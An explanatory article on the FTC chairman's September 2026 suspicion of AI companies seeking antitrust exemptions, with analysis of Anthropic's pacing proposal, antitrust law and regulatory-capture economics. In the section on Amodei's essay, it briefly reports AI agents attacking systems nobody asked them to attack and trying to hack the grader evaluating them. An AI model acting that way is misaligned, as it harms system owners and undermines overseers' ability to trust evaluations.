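# FTC Chairman Ferguson's warning about AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions

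## What Ferguson said and what he was responding to

On Tuesday 15 September 2026, Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said at an event at Georgetown University in Washington that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that ask for an antitrust exemption while also asking for new regulation. Such an exemption shields specified conduct among competitors from US antitrust law, which protects competition among companies. Three days earlier, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, had proposed that rival developers slow down together and asked the federal government for a narrow waiver to let them coordinate. The FTC is one of two federal agencies that could challenge such a slowdown in court.

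### The remarks

The fullest public account is Godoy's (2026) Reuters article, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Ferguson noted that President Donald Trump would set AI policy for the federal government. But he said that, generally, when companies come to Washington for "a host of regulations and an antitrust exemption" at the same time, "all of my alarm bells go off."

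Ferguson first addressed the regulations: "They're asking for barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge." A barrier to entry is a cost or rule that keeps new companies from challenging established ones, called incumbents. "If you combine that with the requested antitrust exemption," he said, then "everyone should be deeply suspicious about this."

Ferguson did not explain, in the words Godoy quoted, why requesting both regulations and an exemption should worry people more than either request alone. He probably meant that the regulations would keep newcomers out while the exemption would let existing companies compete less with each other. That is consistent with what he said a month earlier, at a forum in Aspen in August. He called competition among developers of large language models "pretty ferocious" and said the biggest competitive risks in AI were in the chips,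 power and construction that the models need, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). An agreement to slow down would then reduce competition in the part of the industry where he thought it was working.

Ferguson said that he was giving his personal opinion, and he did not directly name Anthropic. In the quoted remarks, he did not claim that a joint slowdown would be illegal, that the FTC would investigate one, or that the dangers Amodei described are unreal. Godoy nevertheless linked the comments to Amodei's proposal and called them the first public indication of how the Trump administration viewed it.

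Neither the FTC nor Georgetown appears to have released a transcript or recording, so the exact wording depends on Godoy's report. In the summary of a second account, Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, Ferguson casts doubt on the companies' sincerity, which goes a little further than the quotations do. A regulator might be suspicious of a company's request for rules that happen to suit it even if the company sincerely fears what it is building. The quotations are also more reliable than the paraphrase around them. Godoy summarised Amodei as warning that AI agents could become able to shut down the internet in as little as six months and cause billions of dollars in damage. Amodei had written of six to twelve months, of agents taking over the internet with a network of hijacked computers, and of hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

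### The request

Amodei had made both of the requests that Ferguson linked. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that in June 2026 he called for mandatory testing of advanced models for risks that included cyberattacks and biological weapons. The article predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. Amodei made both requests in his 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He promised that Anthropic would give outside safety evaluators the same access as employees, and called on governments to require this of other frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models. He also proposed "pacing", his word for slowing the growth of AI capabilities without halting it, and wrote that some of the coordination this needed was "legally challenging" and would require government support.

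The waiver was narrower than Ferguson's phrase "antitrust exemption" might suggest. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, described it as permission for competitors to discuss safety without legal risk, and without officials having to take part. That falls short of permission to agree on limits to the pace of development. But Amodei plainly hoped the talks would lead to such limits, since his plan has companies in democratic countries setting common safety standards and restricting the rate of unchecked progress. By October, according to the summary of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, which is closer to what Ferguson had described.

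The public events followed one another within a week, as Constantin and Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, recorded them:

- 12 September: Amodei publishes his essay and asks for a narrow waiver.
- 12 September: Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, agrees publicly that "we need to pace the frontier".
- 14 September: Altman says that OpenAI does not intend to wait for an antitrust exemption or for legislation.
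- 15 September: Ferguson speaks at Georgetown.
- 18 September: Four consumers sue Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow down.

By the time Ferguson spoke, the two best-known developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, already disagreed about the exemption, though they agreed on the need to slow down. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman welcomed a "federal framework" of safety standards but said OpenAI could address safety without an exemption. Support for such a framework is one half of the combination Ferguson objected to. It is hard to tell whether his warning applied to OpenAI as well as Anthropic, since he named neither in the quoted remarks.

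### What the FTC does, and what its chairman's opinion is worth

Congress created the FTC more than a century ago as a bipartisan, five-member commission responsible for antitrust and consumer protection, which mostly means pursuing companies that deceive their customers. Ferguson has taken a fairly narrow view of both responsibilities. In April 2026 he told a Senate committee that the FTC was not a "general economic regulator", according to RealClearMarkets' *Andrew Ferguson Rejects Most of Khanservatism* (2026), an opinion piece that approved of his restraint. Koenig (2026) reported in *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'* that at the same hearing he promised to use the agency's existing powers against deceptive claims about AI and AI-assisted fraud, but argued that the FTC should not oversee the technology as a whole. His remark at Georgetown that the president sets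 AI policy was consistent with this view.

The FTC shares its antitrust work with the Antitrust Division of the Justice Department. The Justice Department enforces the Sherman Act of 1890, the oldest federal antitrust statute. Only the Justice Department can bring criminal charges, and executives convicted of price fixing can go to prison. The FTC brings civil cases under a separate statute that bans "unfair methods of competition," which include conduct that the Sherman Act forbids. Because the agencies' work overlaps a good deal, they decide between themselves which one will take each investigation.

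Three days after the Georgetown event, Ferguson defended the FTC's continuing antitrust role, though some people think one antitrust agency is enough. According to Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities*, a Supreme Court decision had left the commission as beholden to the White House as the Justice Department is. Trump had already dismissed the commission's Democratic members, and at the April hearing Democratic senators pressed the remaining Republican leaders on whether they would enforce the law independently (transcript introduced by Lima-Strong, 2026, in *Transcript*).

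Ferguson's remarks at a university event had no legal force. The FTC opens cases and makes rules by a vote of its commissioners, and a company it accuses of breaking the law can take the matter to federal court. Ferguson could not forbid a slowdown by speaking against it, and his approval would not have permitted one, because the Justice Department, the states and private citizens can all bring antitrust cases without the FTC's agreement. The four consumers who sued on 18 September brought such a case and are seeking three times their damages, which the law allows a private plaintiff who wins.

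The remarks are evidence of one important enforcer's leanings. They probably carry more weight than a personal opinion usually would, because the chairman of a less independent FTC has less room to disagree with the White House. Other officials sounded more open at first. On 17 September a top US official said enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem, according to the summary of Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. The October headline about "moat-digging", business slang for building lasting protection against competitors, puts the administration closer to Ferguson's view.

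### The legal terms

Two bakeries in a small town are enough to explain most of the law involved.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements in restraint of trade. It doesn't apply if a baker decides on her own to close on Mondays, but it does if she and her rival agree that both will close. The agreement need not be written, because a court can infer one from what people say and do. Since Section 1 covers only agreements, Amodei could commit Anthropic to outside evaluators without asking permission, but he expected legal trouble over a pace set jointly with competitors.

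Read literally, Section 1 would outlaw many ordinary contracts, so courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints. Under the per se rule, they treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as unreasonable and therefore illegal whatever their justification. If the two bakers agree to charge four dollars a loaf, a judge will not consider evidence that the price is fair or that flour has become expensive. Courts have usually been just as strict with a bare agreement to bake fewer loaves, because scarcity raises prices about as surely as a price agreement does. Antitrust lawyers use the term "output restriction" for an agreement among competitors to make, develop or sell less.

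For most other agreements, courts use the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. Suppose the bakers buy a delivery van together and agree on its route. They give up a little independence, but they may now sell bread in villages that neither could have reached alone, and a court would weigh one effect against the other. Because the benefits that count are benefits to competition, this test could be awkward for AI companies whose best justification is public safety. Much of the legal argument over a slowdown is about this problem.

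An antitrust exemption removes an agreement from this analysis. If Congress passed a law allowing the town's bakers to choose their closing days together, nobody could win an antitrust case against them for doing so. The bakers would still break the law if they used the same meeting to fix the price of bread. How much an exemption permits therefore depends on how narrowly its drafters describe the conduct it covers, and Amodei uses "waiver" to mean a narrow exemption.

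Ferguson was talking only about antitrust exemptions, which people often confuse with liability exemptions. A liability exemption protects a company from being sued for harm that its product causes. It would stop a customer from suing a baker over a piece of glass in a loaf, while an antitrust exemption that let bakers agree on closing days would not. Likewise, an AI developer with an antitrust exemption would remain as exposed as before to lawsuits over damage done by its models.

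The remaining issue is the barrier to entry. Suppose a town required every bakery to have a safety oven costing $200,000. The two bakers who already own such ovens would lose nothing, but a newcomer would have to spend $200,000 before selling any bread. If both bakers asked the town for this rule and, in the same week, for permission to coordinate their closing days, Ferguson would be alarmed, and most people would see why. Yet the rule might still be a good one if cheap ovens really do burn houses down. The bakers' interest in the rule is a reason to check their claims about ovens, but it does not by itself show that the claims are false.

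### Where the three positions part

Ferguson argues that a company that asks for both regulation and an antitrust exemption deserves suspicion for doing so. Amodei holds that developers need to coordinate on safety, that antitrust law impedes some of this coordination, and that the government should therefore permit it within narrow limits. Felstead (2025) had already argued the previous November, in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter safety collaboration even when it is plainly beneficial.

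The third position is that nobody needs an exemption. Altman's practical version was that OpenAI would get on with the work without one. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce raised a more legal version, asking its contributors whether existing principles can already identify genuine and narrowly tailored safety cooperation. People who hold this view may oppose an exemption, as Ferguson does, but for nearly the opposite reason, since they can regard the cooperation itself as welcome and lawful.

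The most basic of the three questions dividing these positions is whether a joint slowdown would be illegal at all. Amodei's request makes sense only if some useful part of a slowdown would be illegal, or if the risk of a lawsuit is enough to scare companies off. The question was already open in June 2026, when *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) examined it after Anthropic had raised the possibility of a coordinated and verified pause.

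Ferguson's suspicion depends on whether safety rules and exemptions protect established companies from competition, and by how much. The effect of a testing requirement could well depend on whether a small company can meet it cheaply.

A promise from one federal agency would not stop a private lawsuit, and a US government waiver would not resolve antitrust issues in other countries. Companies could not request an equivalent waiver from the EU, which, as Constantin pointed out, abolished individual exemptions in 2004.

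## Why Ferguson and others distrust the request

Economists have studied the reasoning behind Ferguson's objection since at least the 1970s, because companies in many industries have asked governments for rules that happened to suit them. Filled in from their work, his argument would run roughly as follows:

1. Safety regulation adds fixed costs, and these weigh most on newcomers.
2. An antitrust exemption lets incumbents agree to compete less.
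3. Each makes the other more profitable. Regulation keeps out the newcomers that weaker competition would attract, and weaker competition raises the profits that regulation protects.
4. A company that asks for both would therefore gain from them whether or not they made anyone safer, so officials should examine its request with unusual care.

The conclusion is a modest one, since it asks officials for scrutiny and not for refusal.

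A fixed cost takes a larger share of a small company's revenue than of a large one's. If an outside audit of an AI model cost a hypothetical $5 million a year, a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.01% of it on the audit, while a startup with $20 million would spend 25%. Erick Erickson, a conservative columnist, made this point against Anthropic in The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026). He contrasted audits with liability for harm, which grows with what a product does and so would cost a large developer more.

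An agreement to compete less could help incumbents even if none of them raised prices. AI developers spend heavily on chips and researchers, partly because a rival might otherwise overtake them. If they all slow down, each can spend less and keep its customers, who would presumably pay the same monthly fee for models that improved more slowly. The lawsuit that consumers filed on 18 September concerns possible harm to paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

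The White House thought the AI industry had a good deal of competition to lose. In March 2026, Ryan Baasch, deputy director of its National Economic Council, said the country was "blessed to have at least five frontier AI labs" and that every week one of them leapfrogged another on some test, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026).

### The economic theories

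George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually obtain their own regulation and that it mainly benefits them. He treated regulation as something an industry obtains from politicians in exchange for votes and campaign money, whereas many economists had assumed that governments regulate to protect the public and sometimes do it badly. If a rule gives ten companies an extra $10 million each and costs fifty million consumers $2 each, the companies have a strong reason to lobby for it, and hardly any consumer will notice it.

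Stigler listed four things an industry might want from government: money, control over the entry of new rivals, measures against substitute products, and help in fixing prices. He thought an industry would usually prefer control over entry to money, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who then share it. This partly explains why the combination of requests worried Ferguson, since newcomers would also come to share the benefit of permission to compete less, unless something kept them out.

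Stigler and Erickson both cite the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines from 1938. By Erickson's count, it approved no new airline for the main long-distance routes in forty years. The board could also exempt agreements among airlines from antitrust law, and in 1971 it let three of them jointly cut flights on some transcontinental routes. That temporary arrangement resembled the combination that alarmed Ferguson, but the board also controlled fares, a far greater power than Amodei has proposed for AI.

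Steven Salop and David Scheffman, in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), explained why a company might welcome a rule that costs it money. The company gains if the rule hurts its rivals so much that the market price rises by more than the company's own cost per unit does. Suppose a rule adds $1 to the cost of each unit a large company sells and $3 to the cost of each unit its small rivals sell. If the rivals cut back and the price rises by $2, the large company makes an extra dollar on every unit and may gain some of its rivals' customers. This strategy can be profitable from the start, even if every rival survives, so it is less risky than selling at a loss to drive rivals out of business, which loses money immediately and may never recover it.

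The theory is a response to a defence that AI companies might offer, that the rules they favour would burden them too. It also extends the argument beyond startups. Erickson thought the competitor most exposed to Anthropic's proposals was Meta, which releases open models that anyone can download and which, by his account, made over $60 billion in profit in 2025. Meta could easily afford an audit fee, but it might struggle with a rule that is hard to satisfy with open models, such as a requirement that developers be able to withdraw a dangerous model after release.

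Bruce Yandle was executive director of the FTC when he published *Bootleggers and Baptists* in 1983. The title refers to laws that close liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws because they disapprove of drinking, and bootleggers support them because they gain customers when the stores are closed. The Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to vote for the law, and the bootleggers can supply money. Yandle observed that regulation tends to last when it has both kinds of support, but this does not mean that the Baptists are wrong about drinking.

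Anthropic's critics tend to cast it as both bootlegger and Baptist. Much of Erickson's column in The Patriot Post traces financial links between the company's investors and groups that campaign on AI safety, which in Yandle's terms would be bootleggers paying Baptists. But Erickson disclosed that he had asked Claude, Anthropic's own model, to piece the connections together and that it wrote almost the whole column, so readers should probably check the links before relying on them.

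### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how a safety rule and a slowdown could support each other. Suppose a newcomer would earn $600 million a year if the incumbents slowed down and $200 million if they competed hard. Entering the market would cost it $400 million a year, and complying with a new safety rule would cost another $300 million.

| What incumbents do | Safety rule? | Newcomer earns | Newcomer pays | Result |
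|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compete | No | 2 | 4 | Newcomer stays out |
| Slow down | No | 6 | 4 | Newcomer enters and the slowdown ends |
| Compete | Yes | 2 | 7 | Newcomer stays out |
| Slow down | Yes | 6 | 7 | Newcomer stays out and the slowdown lasts |

If the incumbents slow down without the rule, the newcomer pays 4, earns 6 and enters. Its models improve faster than theirs, so they start to lose customers and have to speed up again. With the rule, the newcomer would have to pay 7 to earn 6, so it stays out and the incumbents can remain slow. If the incumbents keep competing, the newcomer stays out even without the rule, so the rule only adds to their compliance costs. In this example, incumbents therefore want the rule only if they also plan to slow down, and they can sustain a slowdown only with the rule.

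The rule protects the slowdown only if compliance costs the newcomer more than 2, the profit it would otherwise make. A compliance cost of 1 would raise the cost of entry to 5, and the newcomer would still enter. A rule that exempted newcomers would not protect the slowdown.

Entry might also already be so expensive that the rule makes no difference. If entry cost 8 a year, the newcomer would stay out of a slowed market with or without a compliance cost. Frontier AI may be close to this case. Amodei himself has said that AI tends to concentrate economic power because training and serving powerful models takes so much computing (*David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI,’* Kahn 2026). Ferguson's point about barriers to entry would then matter less. But an exemption alone would be more dangerous, because no newcomer would enter and end a slowdown that the incumbents had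 grown comfortable with.

The example also assumes that the newcomer can leave as easily as it enters, and so stop paying 4 a year once the incumbents speed up and its earnings fall to 2. A real developer has to pay for chips and train a model before it earns anything, so it may never enter if it expects the incumbents to respond quickly. Companies already near the frontier are probably a bigger threat to a slowdown, since they have paid most of these costs. With five such labs, an agreement between two would leave three free to overtake them.

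### Who else objected, and to what

On the day Ferguson spoke, two Republican senators attacked the idea of an exemption at a Judiciary Committee hearing with FBI Director Kash Patel. *Smackdown for AI companies seeking 'antitrust exemption'* (Mark, 2026) reproduces Politico's report of their remarks. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, mocked AI chief executives for wanting control of the government "so we can lock in our monopoly status". This is close to Ferguson's argument, but Cruz made a different one when he added, "if you're about to destroy the world, how about, don't." A company that believes its product is that dangerous can stop developing it without anyone's permission. The obvious answer is that its rivals would carry on, which is why Amodei wants to coordinate with them.

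Josh Hawley of Missouri objected only to the exemption. "Absolutely not," he said, to letting "a small group of three or four" of the most powerful companies in history "collude together". He did not complain about regulation in the quoted remarks, and in 2025 he and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill to make developers of advanced AI take part in federal testing. If Anthropic withdrew its requests for regulation, Ferguson might be less alarmed, but Hawley would have just as much reason to object. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that some other senators had at one stage secured a narrow exemption in that year's defence policy legislation.

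David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's former AI adviser, has accused Anthropic of regulatory capture for longer than any of them. Regulatory capture is regulation that comes to serve the companies it regulates. In October 2025, while still at the White House, Sacks accused the company of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", but he was not talking about antitrust. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that he held Anthropic mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups. The White House had supported a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Anthropic called it "too blunt" and, after it failed, endorsed a major AI bill in California, Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) reported. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, found Sacks's accusation "perplexing" and argued that simple national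 standards could protect smaller companies, according to The Decoder.

Sacks has changed the focus of his criticism several times since. In March 2026 he criticised what he called a "permissioning regime", in which companies would need Washington's approval to release models or sell chips, according to the advocacy site MRC Free Speech America (2026). In August he described an AI regulator as "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that license American drivers. He predicted that models would wait in long queues for approval while China imposed no such constraint, according to Kahn.

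Sacks raised the antitrust issue after Amodei's September essay. In remarks that Erickson quoted in The Patriot Post, he told the companies to stop pretending that antitrust law "has to be suspended so you can form a cartel". He also denied that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and that Amodei had named as a suitable outside evaluator, was independent of Anthropic. His only evidence in the quoted remarks was that METR was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". If an evaluator did favour one company, its audits might cost that company less than its rivals, which is the situation Salop and Scheffman described.

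The October remark about "moat-digging" is harder to weigh because Law360's headline attributes it to the Trump administration as a whole, not to a named official. The word fits Ferguson's fear about newcomers better than Hawley's about collusion. Critics of Anthropic already used it often. An op-ed in the Washington Examiner argued that industries often oppose regulation at first, then change their minds once they have grown large and realise they can use it to build a moat.

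Some critics on the left also distrust the request. The summary of Hanley and Rao's Washington Monthly article, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), calls the request "a ruse", though Hanley and Rao still wanted AI safety talks to take place under a different structure.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also opposed an exemption for AI companies, but the exemption he rejected was from liability rather than antitrust law, so he is not one of these critics.

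### Testing the argument

Suspicion about a company's motives cannot settle whether its proposal is good. Sacks came close to conceding this in March, when he allowed that Anthropic might be acting from ideology rather than a wish to shut out competitors, according to MRC Free Speech America. He still thought a permissioning regime "excessively heavy-handed", an objection that would be just as strong if a charity had proposed the regime. Investors in AI startups, a group that has included Sacks, also have an interest, because they would save money if the rules were never adopted.

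Critics have also inferred the same motive from opposite facts. Erickson faults Amodei for leaving product liability out of his essay, reasoning that liability would cost a large company most. The writer in the Washington Examiner objects that Anthropic endorsed legislation adding liability expenses, because these would burden newcomers. Either inference might be reasonable alone, but together they suggest that a critic who already suspected Anthropic could find confirmation in almost any position it took.

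Anthropic's offer to pause is also hard to interpret, because a company that sincerely feared its own models would make the same offer as one that wanted a cartel. According to an article in Lawfare, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Anthropic gives up nothing unless its rivals accept. If they do, it would halt development of its most lucrative products, but none of them would gain on it in the meantime.

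Better evidence would come from choices that only a sincere company would make. Supporting exemptions for small companies may be one such choice, because in the worked example a newcomer exempt from the compliance cost enters the market and ends the slowdown. According to Kahn, Amodei wrote in August that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow frontier companies down and favour smaller competitors. He said many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below some level of revenue or spending on training, or apply only to the most advanced models. If that is right, it counts against the simplest version of the accusation. It also counts against Erickson's prediction that Anthropic would pass an approval process based on model size and startups would not, because under rules like those Amodei described, companies below the threshold would not need approval.

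A sceptic can still reply that a small company with a small model was never going to disrupt a slowdown at the frontier. A newcomer could do so only if it were about to build a frontier model, and the exemption would stop applying to it at roughly that point. Much then depends on how large the compliance cost is relative to the company's other costs. Kahn granted that big restaurant chains probably find it easier to comply with regulation than small restaurants do, but pointed out that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison is loose, since a restaurant costs so much less to open than an AI lab.

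The argument also depends on what the exemption would permit. An exemption for a coordinated slowdown, which AI companies were seeking by October, would plainly let incumbents compete less, but one for sharing information about dangers might not. A Senate bill of July 2026, listed in AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026), concerns how antitrust law applies to sharing information about the risks of frontier models. If one developer warns another that a certain technique makes models easier to hijack, both can still compete as hard as before. The waiver Amodei asked for falls somewhere in between, because talks about safety could easily turn to how fast each company plans to move.

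Of the two best-known developers, only Anthropic clearly fits the charge of asking for both things, but it had earlier asked for less. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes its call for regulators to issue guidance on the safety coordination that current antitrust law permits. A company planning a cartel would be unlikely to start by asking for such guidance, because it would also help show which conduct remained illegal.

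Ferguson's description fits OpenAI less well, since Altman was not waiting for an exemption, but Ferguson's reasoning might still apply to the company. In the worked example, the incumbents profit from the slowdown no matter who asked for permission. An exemption that Anthropic won would presumably cover OpenAI too. An official who took Ferguson's warning literally would scrutinize Anthropic and could overlook a rival that stood to benefit just as much.

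## Why Anthropic asked for an exemption

Amodei wants both regulation and an antitrust waiver because he thinks AI companies are improving their models faster than they can make them safe, and that a company that slowed down alone would fall behind. If he is right, the companies need a way to slow down together, and he believes antitrust law makes some of the necessary conversations risky. This reasoning does not depend on Anthropic profiting from either regulation or a waiver.

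### The September essay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement). He feared that this could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. He also cited an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the "grader" evaluating them.

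Amodei acknowledged that the incident hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but he worried about a later swarm with similar faults and greater abilities. He saw the problem as industry-wide, not just OpenAI's, since less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic.

People had proposed pausing AI since at least 2023. Amodei thought a pause made little sense then because the models could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree, so researchers could not have used the time to study those dangers. Current models can do these things, so researchers can now learn from studying them. He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment, the work of making models reliably behave as intended.

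Some people who want a slowdown think this is far too optimistic. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants developers to pause as soon as possible while the United States seeks an international agreement.

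Amodei's plan has three steps, which need not happen in order. First, embedded evaluators, the outsiders Anthropic had promised to admit, would check whether each company keeps its safety commitments. Constantin reported that Anthropic's version gives them desks, company laptops and the right to publish what they find. Amodei regards them as the key to verifying any promise to slow down. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could verify the other side's compliance.

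*Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026) points out that much of what Amodei proposed was already law in Europe, and that he did not mention this.

### What the waiver would cover

The waiver is part of the second step, coordination among companies in democracies. According to Stan, Amodei wrote that government mediation would help and that companies would need a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. He apparently thought they could already hold other safety conversations without one. The waiver would not require officials to take part, so he would accept their permission even if they did not mediate.

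This kind of exemption would not make any company slow down. A company could attend the talks, learn what its rivals were willing to do, and carry on as before, or it could stay away. The exemption would remove one obstacle to an agreement, the fear of a lawsuit, but it would not give companies a reason to keep an agreement that each could profit by breaking.

### Why a company might not slow down alone

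The argument that AI companies face this problem is older than Anthropic. Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that competition could lead companies to invest too little in safety. They wrote that fixing this might require companies to solve a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each has a reason not to. Askell and Brundage worked at OpenAI at the time, and Askell later joined Anthropic. Employees of several AI companies made a similar point in *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement they signed before Amodei's essay. They wrote that competitive pressure prevents any single company or country from slowing down on its own, according to The AI Daily Brief.

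Suppose two companies, A and B, each decide whether to race or slow down. The invented scores below show how good each outcome is for them, counting profit and the danger of an accident. A's score comes first.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B slows down, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing down. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 2, although each would have gotten 3 if both had slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

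A promise to slow down changes none of these scores, so each company still gains by breaking it. Suppose an enforceable agreement imposed a penalty of 2 for racing. Racing would then be worth 2 if the other company slowed down and 0 if it raced, while slowing down would still be worth 3 and 1 in the same cases, so both companies would slow down. Any penalty above 1 would have this effect.

Embedded evaluators would not be enough in this example, because A would get more by racing even if they convinced it that B was slowing down. They would be more useful if the companies faced the same choice repeatedly, because B could respond to A's racing by racing too. A would then gain 1 once (4 instead of 3) and lose 1 in every later round (2 instead of 3). A should keep its promise if it expects more than one later round on average, which it will if the chance of another round is always better than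 even. Recursive self-improvement makes this less likely to work. If one burst of racing could put a company permanently ahead, its rivals might never get the chance to respond.

The scores might also be wrong. A company that took the danger seriously might value racing alone at 2.5 instead of 4, since it could cause the disaster itself. It would then prefer to slow down as long as its rival did, and might need only evaluators who could assure it that the rival was slowing down. Anthropic claims to be in roughly this position, and has said it expects to slow down if other leading developers verifiably do the same. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield likewise thought companies would cooperate more readily if they trusted each other more and had less to gain by cheating. A waiver that covered only conversations would therefore do the most good among companies that already took the danger seriously,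 and would do little to restrain a company that still valued racing alone at 4.

### Who is missing from the table

The same scores could describe two bakers setting the price of bread. Racing corresponds to charging three dollars a loaf, and slowing down corresponds to charging four. Each baker would like both to charge four, but each is tempted to undercut the other, so bread costs three dollars. Customers benefit at the bakers' expense. Antitrust law deliberately keeps sellers in this position by forbidding the agreements that would let them escape it.

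The companies' choice also affects their customers. Suppose customers get 6 when both companies race, because models improve quickly, and 3 when both slow down. If the companies move from a race to a slowdown, they gain 2 between them and their customers lose 3, for a combined loss of 1.

The slowdown could still be worthwhile if it protected the wider public. Preventing an expected harm of 5 would easily justify it, but preventing an expected harm of 0.5 would not be enough to excuse the companies for restricting competition. The companies' own scores would be the same in both cases, so the case for a waiver depends on evidence about danger to other people. Antitrust lawyers disagree about whether a court could consider that evidence.

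Newcomers would also have no say in which kind of limit A and B chose unless somebody invited them to the talks. If A and B agreed on a maximum rate of progress for the whole industry, a third company that could have overtaken them would have to stay behind. If they restrained only the most advanced models, the third company could catch up while they waited.

Amodei wrote that society must have a say in how people use AI and that pacing would give the public more time to deliberate. But private talks among developers would be an odd way to give the public a say. This is perhaps a reason to prefer the government mediation he wanted over permission alone, which he was willing to accept.

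### The regulation Anthropic also wants

Until 2026 Anthropic mostly supported transparency laws, which make developers disclose their safety procedures and test results. Amodei had feared that stricter rules, written before the risks were clear, would create pointless paperwork and miss the real dangers. He changed his mind in June 2026, partly because of the hacking ability of Anthropic's own model, Claude Mythos Preview. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared frontier models to aircraft, which American regulators can ground for failing safety tests.

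Amodei proposed that a qualified third party test every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation under government inspection. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other dangers arrive sooner. If a model posed an unacceptable risk in any of these areas, the government could block its release. Amodei also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. According to The Decoder, an accompanying proposal, the Advanced AI Framework, combined these duties for developers with spending on society's ability to withstand an attack.

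On 30 November he went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which set out five principles for legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, described them:

- Risk assessment: developers would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
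- Testing: government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models, and the government could block a model's training and internal use as well as its release.
- Embedded evaluators: every frontier developer would have to admit them.
- A speed limit: developers might have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve future ones.
- Pacing: legislation would moderate the rate at which capabilities advance across the industry.

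The speed limit is meant for what Amodei calls "full" recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human intervention or understanding. Companies already use AI for a lot of routine research, and he did not propose stopping that. He suggested an initial wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. Lifland estimated that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He called both figures highly uncertain and recommended a longer wait.

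An antitrust waiver is not one of the five principles. Amodei may still want one, but legislation of this kind would make it less important. Companies do not make an agreement with each other by obeying the same law, and the government can use the law to punish a company that races, which permission to talk would not let anyone do. Amodei gave much the same reason when he wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution, because "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public. He also changed his description of the plan's second step, from companies coordinating with government support where the law made this difficult, in September, to democratic governments and industry governing the pace together, by November.

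The collective action problem could also explain the combination of requests that alarmed Ferguson. Companies in a prisoner's dilemma may need to talk to each other to agree on a sensible limit, and they need a law to stop any of them from breaking it. The combination alone, like Anthropic's offer to pause, is therefore weak evidence of whether a company is sincere or wants to form a cartel.

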